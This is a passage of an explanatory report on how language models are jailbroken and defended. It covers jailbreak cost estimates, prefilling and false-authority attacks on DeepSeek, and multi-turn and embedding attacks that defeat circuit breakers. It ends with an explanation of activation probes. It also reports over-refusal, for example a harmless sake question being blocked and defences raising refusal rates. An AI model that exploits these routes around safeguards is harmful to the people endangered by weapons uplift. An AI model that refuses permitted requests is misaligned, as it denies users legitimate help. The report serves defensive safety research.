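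All four models refused nearly every request without a jailbreak. The researchers sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if any reply gave real help. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. A test using only plain requests would have rated Gemini as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Without a jailbreak, no model answered any request that stated a harmful purpose. But in Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave notes that attackers using a jailbreak could get these requests answered almost as easily as the others. He thinks developers are missing an easy improvement by not training against stated intent, because intent is harder to hide over a long project than in a single question. Developers may see little point in such training because an attacker can leave the intent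 out.

### What a jailbreak costs

The figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also modelled someone who tries attacks in random order and stops at the first that works.

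This imagined attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Survivors face a longer test of 103 requests in all. Suppose one candidate in ten survives. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests. If a request costs 5 cents and one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak, the expected cost is

17.5 × $0.05 × 50 ≈ $44

The researchers then raise the estimate if the successful attacks resemble one another, because ten versions of one trick expose fewer separate weaknesses than ten different tricks. If this overlap doubled the amount of searching needed, the cost in this example would be about $88.

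With FAR.AI's data, the estimated cost in the attacker model is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges leave out biology, where the calculation included no universal jailbreak for either model. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings the researchers chose, but the ranking of the domains is less reliable. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by average cost, at $24, but its most expensive in the attacker model, at $206. Both methods assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

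For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI could give only a lower bound of about $14,200. As with the bound for a clean red-teaming result, the reasoning is that universal jailbreaks probably make up less than 0.3% of the whole pool. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so there could still be many that random search rarely finds. The bound is the same for every model and domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, including biology for Grok and Gemini, because it depends on how hard FAR.AI looked. It therefore cannot show which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

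### What the test left out

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because each would need a new search against a live model, which would cost too much across so many attacks and requests. They acknowledge adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore probably overstates the robustness of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more than that of the other two. The universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported came only weeks after 1,500 static attacks had failed to produce one. Gleave says a determined expert still needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards.

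Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, tested 15 closed models from five companies with single-message attacks and with attacks that adapted over several turns. Depending on the model, the single-message attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time and the adaptive attacks 8% to 88% of the time. Cisco concluded that a model's result on single messages does not reliably predict how it will do in a longer conversation.

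The graders in FAR.AI's test probably made models look safer than they were. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the graders had missed 24% of the successes and counted only 2% of the failures as successes. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so some of the models' apparent strength there may come from grading errors. An attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold, if the graders missed a third of its successes. The miss rate must vary between attacks, though, since ten expert attacks passed the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3.

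FAR.AI did not test harmless requests either, so a developer could do well in its tests by blocking too much. When Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a sensitive biology question and passed it to a less capable model.

### Was it the training or the filters?

Outside tests of a chatbot usually measure its training, filters and monitors together. Suppose a company's filter stops 95% of attacks and its model refuses 90% of the rest, so 0.5% of attacks succeed. A competitor with no filter would need a model that refuses 99.5% of attacks to match that. The two products would look equally safe from outside, but if someone stole the weights of both models, attacks would succeed 20 times as often on the first company's model.

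A strong result for a product is therefore weak evidence about RLHF. FAR.AI did collect some data that help to separate the layers. For requests without a jailbreak, it recorded how often the company's system blocked them before the model wrote anything. These are the averages over both sets of requests:

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
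| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

None of these requests reached Claude Fable 5, so its perfect score on them doesn't measure its refusal training. Biology is the only domain where every company blocked most requests in advance, and it is also where Grok and Gemini held up best, which suggests that filters contributed a good deal to their resistance. Gleave attributes the pattern partly to companies' early commitments, which focused on biological weapons, and to the fact that safeguards take about a year to refine. He also thinks safe and dangerous requests are easier to distinguish in biology than in chemistry.

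The strongest evidence for training is GPT-5.6 Sol's result in chemistry. OpenAI's system blocked only 1% of plain chemical requests in advance, about the same as Google's, yet Gemini had universal jailbreaks in that domain and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. The difference came from later in the process, perhaps from refusal training but possibly from a monitor reading the model's reasoning or answer. The table also covers only plain requests, and a filter may treat disguised ones quite differently. SpaceXAI's system blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, but chemistry was still Grok's cheapest domain in the attacker model.

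*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) describes attacks designed to test each layer of defence separately. The researchers ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one message per attack. The overall success rate was 22.6%, which they consider an underestimate because it excludes replies that leak part of the harmful information. Outsiders using this method still have to infer which layer stopped an attack, whereas a developer can find out by switching layers off. Anthropic did this when it measured how many more messages its automated attacker needed with the safeguards on.

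Some benchmarks score models in a way that favors filters. Scale Labs assigns a harm score of zero when a filter blocks a harmful request, but does not count it as a refusal when a filter blocks a harmless one. A company could therefore improve its safety score by tightening its filter, without worsening its over-refusal score.

Companies can also change filters without announcing it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test vary from day to day, and cites this as evidence that companies keep adjusting the safeguards. A result from July may not describe the product people use in December, even if the model has the same name.

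### A model with little besides its refusals

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows what can happen when filters contribute little. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent it requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack:

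| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Prefilling the reply with a fake safety assessment | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, so their tests included any filters it applied, but those filters evidently stopped almost nothing. The public jailbreak had circulated on social media and worked unchanged. Prefilling also succeeded almost every time, about two years after Qi and colleagues described the weakness and a partial remedy.

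These results show how badly refusal training can fail, though another developer's training might have resisted all three attacks. The results matter for the overall risk because this was a capable model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that the model was about eight months behind the leading ones. DeepSeek can repair its online service but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

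### Why the scoreboards disagree

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models than FAR.AI's July test. It reports the chance that a single attempt, made in one or several messages, gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% for chemical and 6.2% for biological. If attempts were independent, someone with a 2.9% chance each time would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

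Gray Swan also ran a public competition from November 16 to 27. About 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model. The competition counted every message as an attempt, while an attempt in the weapons tests can include several messages, so even Gray Swan's own figures are not all comparable.

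These percentages are consistent with FAR.AI's zeros, because FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. An attack that works on 70% adds nothing to that count but has a 70% success rate on a per-attempt measure. FAR.AI's count is most relevant to someone who wants a reliable tool for a long project, while Gray Swan's rate is closer to the experience of someone who needs one answer and is willing to keep trying.

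*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 1, 2026) presents an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Four of the index's five components are public tests, and the fifth uses common jailbreak techniques. The index currently covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through each company's own service, but runs open-weight models itself without filters. The results fairly compare what a determined person can get from each model, but they don't compare refusal training well, because filters may also be blocking requests to the closed models.

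### Are the answers any use?

A successful jailbreak may still produce a poor answer, a loss of quality that Nikolić and colleagues (2025) named the jailbreak tax. Checking instructions for a weapon would be difficult and dangerous, so they instead jailbroke a model trained to refuse mathematics questions and marked its answers. Its accuracy fell by up to 92%, according to Cognitive Revolution.

However, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the tax almost disappears in newer frontier models. Jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The same pattern appeared with Wei and colleagues' encoded requests, since a more capable model can more easily follow a convoluted prompt and answer the question inside it.

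FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were correct or how much they would help an attacker. Its graders looked for specific, relevant detail, and the people who checked their work were experts in red-teaming, not in weapons. The 385 expert-guided jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are therefore evidence that the model complied in detail, but some of its answers may have been wrong. Gleave advises against relying on the jailbreak tax for safety, which seems right because the most recent evidence points to a very small one.

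### Misuse outside the laboratory

People have used AI to cause harm or prepare for it in several documented cases. Google detected and disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. In 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, which Timm and colleagues cite as an example of misuse by a state. The soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used AI in planning the explosion. A lawsuit in Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped people who carried out mass shootings.

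Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge reported in 2026 that Boko Haram, the jihadist group based in Nigeria, uses AI models in combat and in its daily operations. Gleave says that this includes developing and troubleshooting explosives, and that the group's cells train one another in jailbreaking. A safety case that assumes each attacker must find jailbreaks alone would underestimate such a group.

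None of these cases shows how much the AI added. Someone who asks a chatbot about explosives might have found the same information elsewhere, and a state's hackers were already skilled. The cases also give little idea of how common misuse is, because companies can report only what they detect on their own services, and nobody monitors a model running on a private computer. The cases do show that the kinds of attackers described in threat models exist, and that some of them know how to get past refusals.

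### Has defence gained the advantage?

Gleave spent much of a decade arguing that attackers would keep the advantage over machine-learning systems. He now thinks defenders have the advantage, given the right technology, when an attacker needs detailed harmful help over many turns. Imperceptible noise can fool an image classifier because the attacker needs only one wrong label. A language model has to interpret the attacker's request correctly and give coherent help for thousands of tokens, and a monitor can detect the misuse at any point.

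Reasoning models help the defender further, because a jailbroken model's chain of thought tends to include the harmful plan. Gleave's optimism rests more on monitoring than on refusal training. If he could choose only one safeguard, he would make the model reason before it answers and have a monitor read the whole transcript. If he could add a second, he would train the model to reason about whether to refuse.

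The FAR.AI results partly support Gleave. Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent about a year or more improving layered defences, and FAR.AI's attacks found no universal jailbreak for either company's models. But those attacks could not adapt. Anthropic's adaptive automated attacker got past the company's weapons classifiers, though with tools that outsiders lack. This does not refute Gleave, but it suggests that the defenders' advantage could shrink as attackers automate.

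Gleave himself qualifies the claim considerably. He thinks researchers may underrate jailbreaks aimed at a single request, and an attacker who needs only one missing fact gives a monitor little to detect. Probes take little compute, but they can fail together if they use the same activations. Banning accounts achieves little while resellers offer new ones, so he would require a minimum deposit to make replacing them expensive. He worries most about dual-use requests, which an attacker and a defender might word identically. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, so better safeguards on closed models may mainly drive attackers to open ones.

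Anthropic does not consider its own filters good enough for its next models. Its CEO, Amodei (2026), announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This pause is separate from the delay in training its next model, which Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Four months earlier, Anthropic's system had blocked every plain harmful request in FAR.AI's test, and its model had withstood all 1,500 attacks. A more capable model can do more damage each time a safeguard fails, so a failure rate that was acceptable for Claude Fable 5 may be too high for its successors.

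## Can changing a model's internal representations stop harmful output?

A safeguard inside a model would be copied along with its weights, unlike a filter on a company's servers. Orgad and colleagues' pruning came close to such a safeguard, but they meant it as a research tool. The best-known attempt at a practical defence is the circuit breaker, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Several of them worked at the security company Gray Swan.

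Zou and colleagues argue that there are too many possible attacks for any developer to train a model against them all, but that the answers a developer wants to prevent are a smaller and better-defined set. They hold that a model has to pass through internal states associated with harmful output to write one of these answers, and that the representation behind a harmful answer "is independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If training can disrupt those states without disturbing the ones behind harmless answers, the model will be unable to finish a harmful answer even under an attack that nobody foresaw.

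One argument for circuit breakers is that a long answer gives them many chances to work. Suppose a model with circuit breakers has a 5% chance of breaking off at each token of a harmful answer. It would complete a 100-token answer about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). This calculation treats the tokens as independent, but an attack that changes how the model represents the whole answer could avoid all the chances at once.

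Zou and colleagues say circuit breakers aim to remove the hazard itself, which is the model's ability to produce harmful output. In their account, a filter reduces the model's exposure to attacks, and adversarial training removes particular vulnerabilities.

### From reading activations to changing them

The method comes from representation engineering, which Zou, Phan and other researchers set out in 2023. This approach studies broad patterns in a model's activations rather than starting from individual neurons and connections. Its tools include classifiers that read a concept from the activations and vectors that researchers add to the activations to change behaviour. Arditi and colleagues later used such vectors to change refusal behaviour.

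Someone has to add such a vector every time the model runs. The 2023 work also included a way to make the change permanent, which was to fine-tune the weights with a loss calculated from activations instead of from text. A later method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), used a loss of this kind to make models forget hazardous knowledge. It pushes the activations for dangerous material towards a random vector r, multiplied by a large number k, by minimising the distance

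‖a′ − k r‖

where a′ is the new activation. Zou and colleagues found that this approach needed extensive tuning of k, and when they tried it for circuit breaking, the training did not converge. They wanted a target that would be as little use as possible for continuing a harmful answer, so they chose to make the new activation perpendicular to the old one.

### Representation rerouting step by step

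Their main technique, representation rerouting, uses two sets of examples. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text, which the researchers generated with a model that did not refuse harmful requests. They left out anything too similar to the requests in their tests. The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

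Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so the researchers had to elicit the internal states that produce harmful answers. To do this, they removed some of the requests from the circuit-breaker set and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing direct harmful requests. When they left those refusals out, the model resisted attacks better but lost some of its general ability.

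At each training step, the researchers run the same harmful text through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training. If a is the original activation and a′ is the new one, the rerouting loss is

L_s = ReLU( cos(a, a′) ), where cos(a, a′) = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖)

The cosine similarity, cos, depends only on the angle between the two activations. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

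Suppose the original activation is (1, 0). The two models start out identical, so the new activation is also (1, 0) and the loss is 1. If training turns the new activation to (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, the cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and so is the loss. At (0, 1), which is at a right angle to the original, the loss is 0. Turning the activation further, to (−0.6, 0.8), gives a cosine of −0.6, but ReLU keeps the loss at 0. Lengthening the activation from (1, 0) to (2, 0) leaves the loss at 1 because the cosine is still 1.

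The training loss rules out an activation's old direction without specifying a new one, so the model may produce nonsense instead of a refusal. In two dimensions, the directions perpendicular to the old one would all lie on a single line, but Llama 3's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which leaves a 4,095-dimensional space of perpendicular directions.

For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

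L_r = ‖a − a′‖

If a harmless activation also turned from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), its retain loss would be √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89, and training would tend to pull it back. The total loss combines the two, with weights that change during training:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α t/2T

Here t is the current step, T is the number of steps, and α sets the overall scale. For Llama 3, the researchers used α = 10 and T = 150, so the weight on rerouting falls linearly from about 10 to 5 while the weight on retention rises linearly from about 0 to 5. Training focuses first on disrupting harmful activations, then gives increasing weight to preserving the others.

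The researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained only a small set of added weights. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the finished model needs no more computation to run than the original.

### What the first tests found

Zou and colleagues tested their models with requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, sent both plainly and under nine kinds of attack. They compared their models with the original chatbots and with a model from the Mistral family that had been adversarially trained to resist requests with computer-optimised text added.

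| Measure | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success over ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% | 31.7% |
| Computer-optimised text | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% | 46.9% |
| Rewriting by another model | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% | 59.9% |
| Conversation score out of 10 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |
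| Average on six knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 |

Adversarial training worked best against the attack used in training, and much less well against most others. Circuit breakers made every kind of attack tested less successful without training on any of them, and with almost no loss of general ability. The adversarially trained model started from a different fine-tuned version of Mistral, so adversarial training may not be the only reason for its lower ability scores.

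Over-refusal also rose only a little. On 500 ordinary requests from real conversations, the refusal rate went from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. The adversarially trained model refused 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 20.6%.

The method also worked outside plain text. In a model that accepts images, it cut the success rate of attacks using manipulated pictures from 91% to 14%. When the researchers forced an AI agent to begin its reply by calling a software function, the agent carried out harmful requests 14% of the time, down from 82% without the method.

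In one experiment, researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong in the category a model was trained on, but in other categories it depended on how closely the test resembled the training examples. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Developers therefore need to supply examples of the harms they want to prevent, even though they don't have to foresee every attack.

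### Training against attacks on activations

Latent adversarial training also alters a model's internal states, but does so to imitate an attacker. Ordinary adversarial training is slow when it has to search through combinations of words for attack prompts that succeed. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoid this search by altering the model's activations directly.

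They treat the model as two parts. The part f turns a prompt x into activations, and g turns activations into an answer. For each harmful prompt, they look for a change δ (delta) to the activations, no larger than a set limit, that makes a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible:

choose δ to minimise L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

The loss L is lower when the answer is more likely. They then adjust the model's weights so that it gives the refusal y despite the change:

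choose the weights to minimise L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation scores above 1 along a refusal direction, and a harmful request scores 3. An attacker who can shift the score by 2.5 lowers it to 0.5 and gets an answer. To refuse under this attack, the model has to learn to give the request a score above 3.5, or to base its refusals on other directions as well. The researchers expected training against such attacks to work for many different prompts, because activations are a more abstract representation of text than the words themselves.

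Their tests on Llama 3 include a useful comparison with refusal training on the same kind of data:

| Attack | Original Llama 3 | More refusal training | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Computer-optimised text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, though its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The full method also attacks the numbers that represent the input tokens, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of attacking deeper activations. In separate tests on Llama 2, the method used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as the adversarial training method in Zou and colleagues' comparison. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a version that needs even less compute,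 but its tests cover models that classify text, not models that write answers.

### Better than refusal training?

Good scores like these could support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that internal methods do better than refusal training on the same tests. A stronger one is that they stop attacks unlike any their developers considered. The strongest is that they withstand attackers who know how the defence works.

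Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison supports the weakest claim. Zou and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because their circuit-breaker models received extra training on harmful examples and the original chatbots did not. Some of the improvement might have come from the extra examples rather than the method.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *X-Boundary*. They used several methods to train three chatbots on harmful conversations that run over several turns. They then tested the models with three multi-turn attacks. These are the results for the strongest attack, with the attack success rate first and the over-refusal rate on one set of harmless requests second:

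| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.5% / 8.0% | 76.0% / 1.7% | 70.0% / 4.3% |
| Imitating refusals | 19.5% / 22.0% | 21.0% / 29.3% | 37.5% / 29.3% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 17.5% / 17.3% | 38.0% / 11.7% | 44.5% / 20.3% |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5% / 36.0% | 15.5% / 34.0% | 15.0% / 55.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% / 8.0% | 17.5% / 5.3% | 16.0% / 10.3% |

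On Llama 3, circuit breaking stopped only slightly more attacks than preference training and refused twice as many harmless requests. On the other two models, it stopped clearly more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. Lu and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as what methamphetamine does to the body. The activations for these questions are close to those for harmful requests, so rerouting disrupts both.

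Their own method, X-Boundary, keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds a third, which makes the activations for refusals perpendicular to those for helpful answers to borderline questions. Models trained this way refused harmless requests less than a quarter as often as models trained with circuit breaking, with about the same protection. The training conversations and the attack came from the same earlier project, so the test measures resistance to a familiar attack. For such attacks, the result is good evidence that an internal method can improve on refusal training.

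How often a circuit-breaker model refuses harmless requests also depends on its training data. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 released by Zou and colleagues on harmless requests worded to seem harmful. It complied with 52.4% of them, compared with 92% for the original chatbot. A circuit-breaker model that Yousefpour's team trained on different data complied with 89.2%. Attacks succeeded at similar rates against both circuit-breaker models, averaging 8.6% for the team's model and 8.0% for the released one.

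Yousefpour and colleagues' alternative, RepBend, pushes harmful activations as far as possible from their original positions instead of stopping at a right angle. It cut average attack success to 3.1%, and the model complied with 89.2% of the harmless requests. However, some of their training examples came from the same collection as those requests, which probably helped both of the models they trained.

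Counting refusals can miss another kind of damage, garbled replies. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorRep* that the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 produced garbled text in 77% of its replies to harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 22% for the Mistral version. Zou and colleagues checked for incoherent text in their own over-refusal test but used everyday requests, so the damage seems to be concentrated on sensitive subjects.

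### Unfamiliar attacks

Zou and colleagues did not train their models on any of the attacks in the HarmBench tests, so the low success rates are some evidence that the protection generalises. But they limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and Li and colleagues (2024) then found that people could get past circuit breakers by spreading an attack over several turns.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) examined why multi-turn jailbreaks work. They automated a multi-turn attack with ten harmful goals, and 54.2% of attempts succeeded against the version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers. The original chatbot was only slightly worse at resisting the attack.

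The researchers next carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the model's activations for the final, harmful answers. They had trained a classifier to tell Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker examples from the retain examples, and it was more than 99% accurate on single-turn text. When they gave the model the same harmful answer preceded by more turns of the earlier conversation, the classifier tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. With the whole conversation included, the activations were closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones.

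This is direct evidence against the premise that the internal states that produce a harmful answer do not depend on the attack. The wording of the answer stayed the same, but the model's activations changed because a language model computes the activations at each token from all the text before it. Different attacks may still lead to similar states, and the HarmBench results suggest that many do. But a conversation that builds gradually toward harm can lead to states unlike those in the circuit-breaker set.

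The model may still have represented the danger in a form the classifier could not detect. That would not have helped the defence, because the circuit breakers had been trained on the same examples and also failed to respond.

Training on more examples can close much of the gap. When Lu and colleagues trained circuit breakers on multi-turn conversations, the attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied succeeded 10% of the time against Llama 3, down from 34% for the original. These rates are not comparable with the 54.2% because the two teams ran the attack differently. But circuit breakers were supposed to remove the need to add examples for each new kind of attack.

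Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of defences for *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They tried five attacks on each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attack worked. This measure is much harsher than an average. The results for Llama 3 were:

| Defence | Computer-optimised text | Natural prompts from another model | Any of the five attacks | Compliance with harmless requests |
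|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Circuit breakers again stopped nearly all the attacks with optimised text. They did little against natural-sounding prompts that a different type of language model generated, and an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 56% of the time. The circuit breakers' high compliance score is also less impressive because Zou and colleagues had included the test's requests in the retain set.

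Adding one new kind of attack to the tests can greatly raise the measured success rate against a defense, as happened with MixAT. This method rewords harmful requests and then trains the model against small changes to the numbers that represent the reworded text. *MixAT* (2025) reports that at least one attack succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests in its own tests. Hu and colleagues tested a variant of the method and found a rate of 77%. Nearly all of those successes came from the natural prompts, which the original tests had not included. The other four attacks together could have succeeded on at most 10% of the requests.

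Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training. They argue that earlier methods train thoroughly around each example but use too few examples to represent the range of prompts people might write. They therefore generated 1,600 varied prompts that tend to lead to harmful answers, and trained the model against attacks on these. This gave by far the best result in the table. But the prompts came from the same kind of generator as the natural prompts in the test, so the 32% doesn't measure the success rate of an unfamiliar attack. Broader coverage was also not enough by itself, since attacks still succeeded on 88% of requests when the model trained on the generated prompts without the further attacks on them.

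Internal methods have done better against attacks copied from other models. An attacker can develop optimised text on an open-weight model and use it on a closed one. Wertheizer and colleagues found that these attacks transfer more easily between related models with similar activation patterns. Their method, AnchorRep, trains a model so that its activations for harmful prompts no longer follow the same pattern as another model's. They trained each of five models on only 30 harmful prompts, then tested them on 2,000 attacks developed on 20 models. At most 1.1% succeeded against any defended model, whereas 36% had succeeded against Mistral before the training. The models gained this protection without training on any attacks, although all 2,000 used the same technique.

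### Attackers who know the defence

Circuit breakers failed an early test of this kind. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) strengthened one of the attacks that Zou and colleagues had used. It changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, so the attacker needs the model's weights but doesn't have to find real words that work. In the original evaluation, the attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against the Mistral model and 9.6% against Llama 3. The improved attack raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When the researchers also checked 20 replies for each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them showed it had worked, both rates reached 100%.

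Schwinn and Geisler call this kind of attacker unrealistically strong for a closed model, whose users can send only text. The attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three chatbots without circuit breakers. It matters mostly for open-weight models and because it weakens the original claim. Zou and colleagues had used attacks on embeddings and activations to approximate the worst an attacker could do, but the low success rates they found turned out to reflect a weak attack.

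A year later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that text alone could defeat circuit breakers. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the defence, and it succeeded on every HarmBench request they tested. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, and attribute the failures to the limited range of those attacks. This explanation fits circuit breakers only loosely, since they learn from harmful answers rather than attacks, but a fixed set of harmful answers can evidently leave gaps too. Bailey and colleagues (2024) also found that attackers could get harmful answers while making the model's activations look harmless to several defences that rely on them.

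Latent adversarial training has not eliminated jailbreaks either. Sheshadri and colleagues found their Llama 3 model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but they still succeeded.

AnchorRep's results are more mixed. Wertheizer and colleagues ran five existing attacks directly on each of five defended models, with full access to the weights. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations and raised it in none. But attacks on embeddings still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time against the two largest models, and on Llama 3 the defence lowered the success rate of an attack that reframes the meaning of a request only from 50% to 42%. Nasr and colleagues caution that standard attacks, even when run on the defended model, provide weaker evidence about a defence than attacks designed specifically against it.

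Supporters of internal methods can answer some of these criticisms. Zou and colleagues said from the start that their claims covered only single-turn conversations, and they too described the embedding attack as unrealistic. They helped Schwinn and Geisler with the re-evaluation. They presented circuit breakers as a complement to monitoring and other safeguards, and Lu and colleagues recommend using X-Boundary alongside RLHF.

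None of this refutes the result from Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks needed only text. But they gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how much harder each defence made an attack. If circuit breakers force an attacker to make thousands more attempts, a company has more time to notice, but this does much less to protect a downloaded copy, which the company cannot monitor.

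## Can monitors that read a model's activations catch misuse?

A probe uses activations that the model has already computed to score how likely a conversation is to be harmful. The developer decides what to do about a high score, such as stopping the reply or sending the conversation for a closer check. Unlike circuit breakers, which change the activations behind a harmful answer, a probe leaves the model unchanged. A bad probe can therefore block harmless conversations, but it cannot garble the model's answers, as representation rerouting sometimes did. However, people with a downloaded copy of the model can leave the probe out, as they can with any other filter.

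### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, calculated like the scores along a refusal direction. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns w · h + b into a probability, p. If p is above a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alert.

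Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the weights are (0.8, −0.5), and b is −1. An activation of (3, 1) gives a sum of 2.4 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.9 and a probability of 71%. An activation of (1, 2) gives −1.2 and 23%. With a threshold of 50%, the probe flags only the first.

To train a probe, a developer runs conversations labelled harmful or harmless through the model, records the activations, and adjusts the probe's w and b until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

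A probe that can stop a reply midway must score every token, but the training labels often cover whole conversations. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one goes on to discuss weapons, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%.

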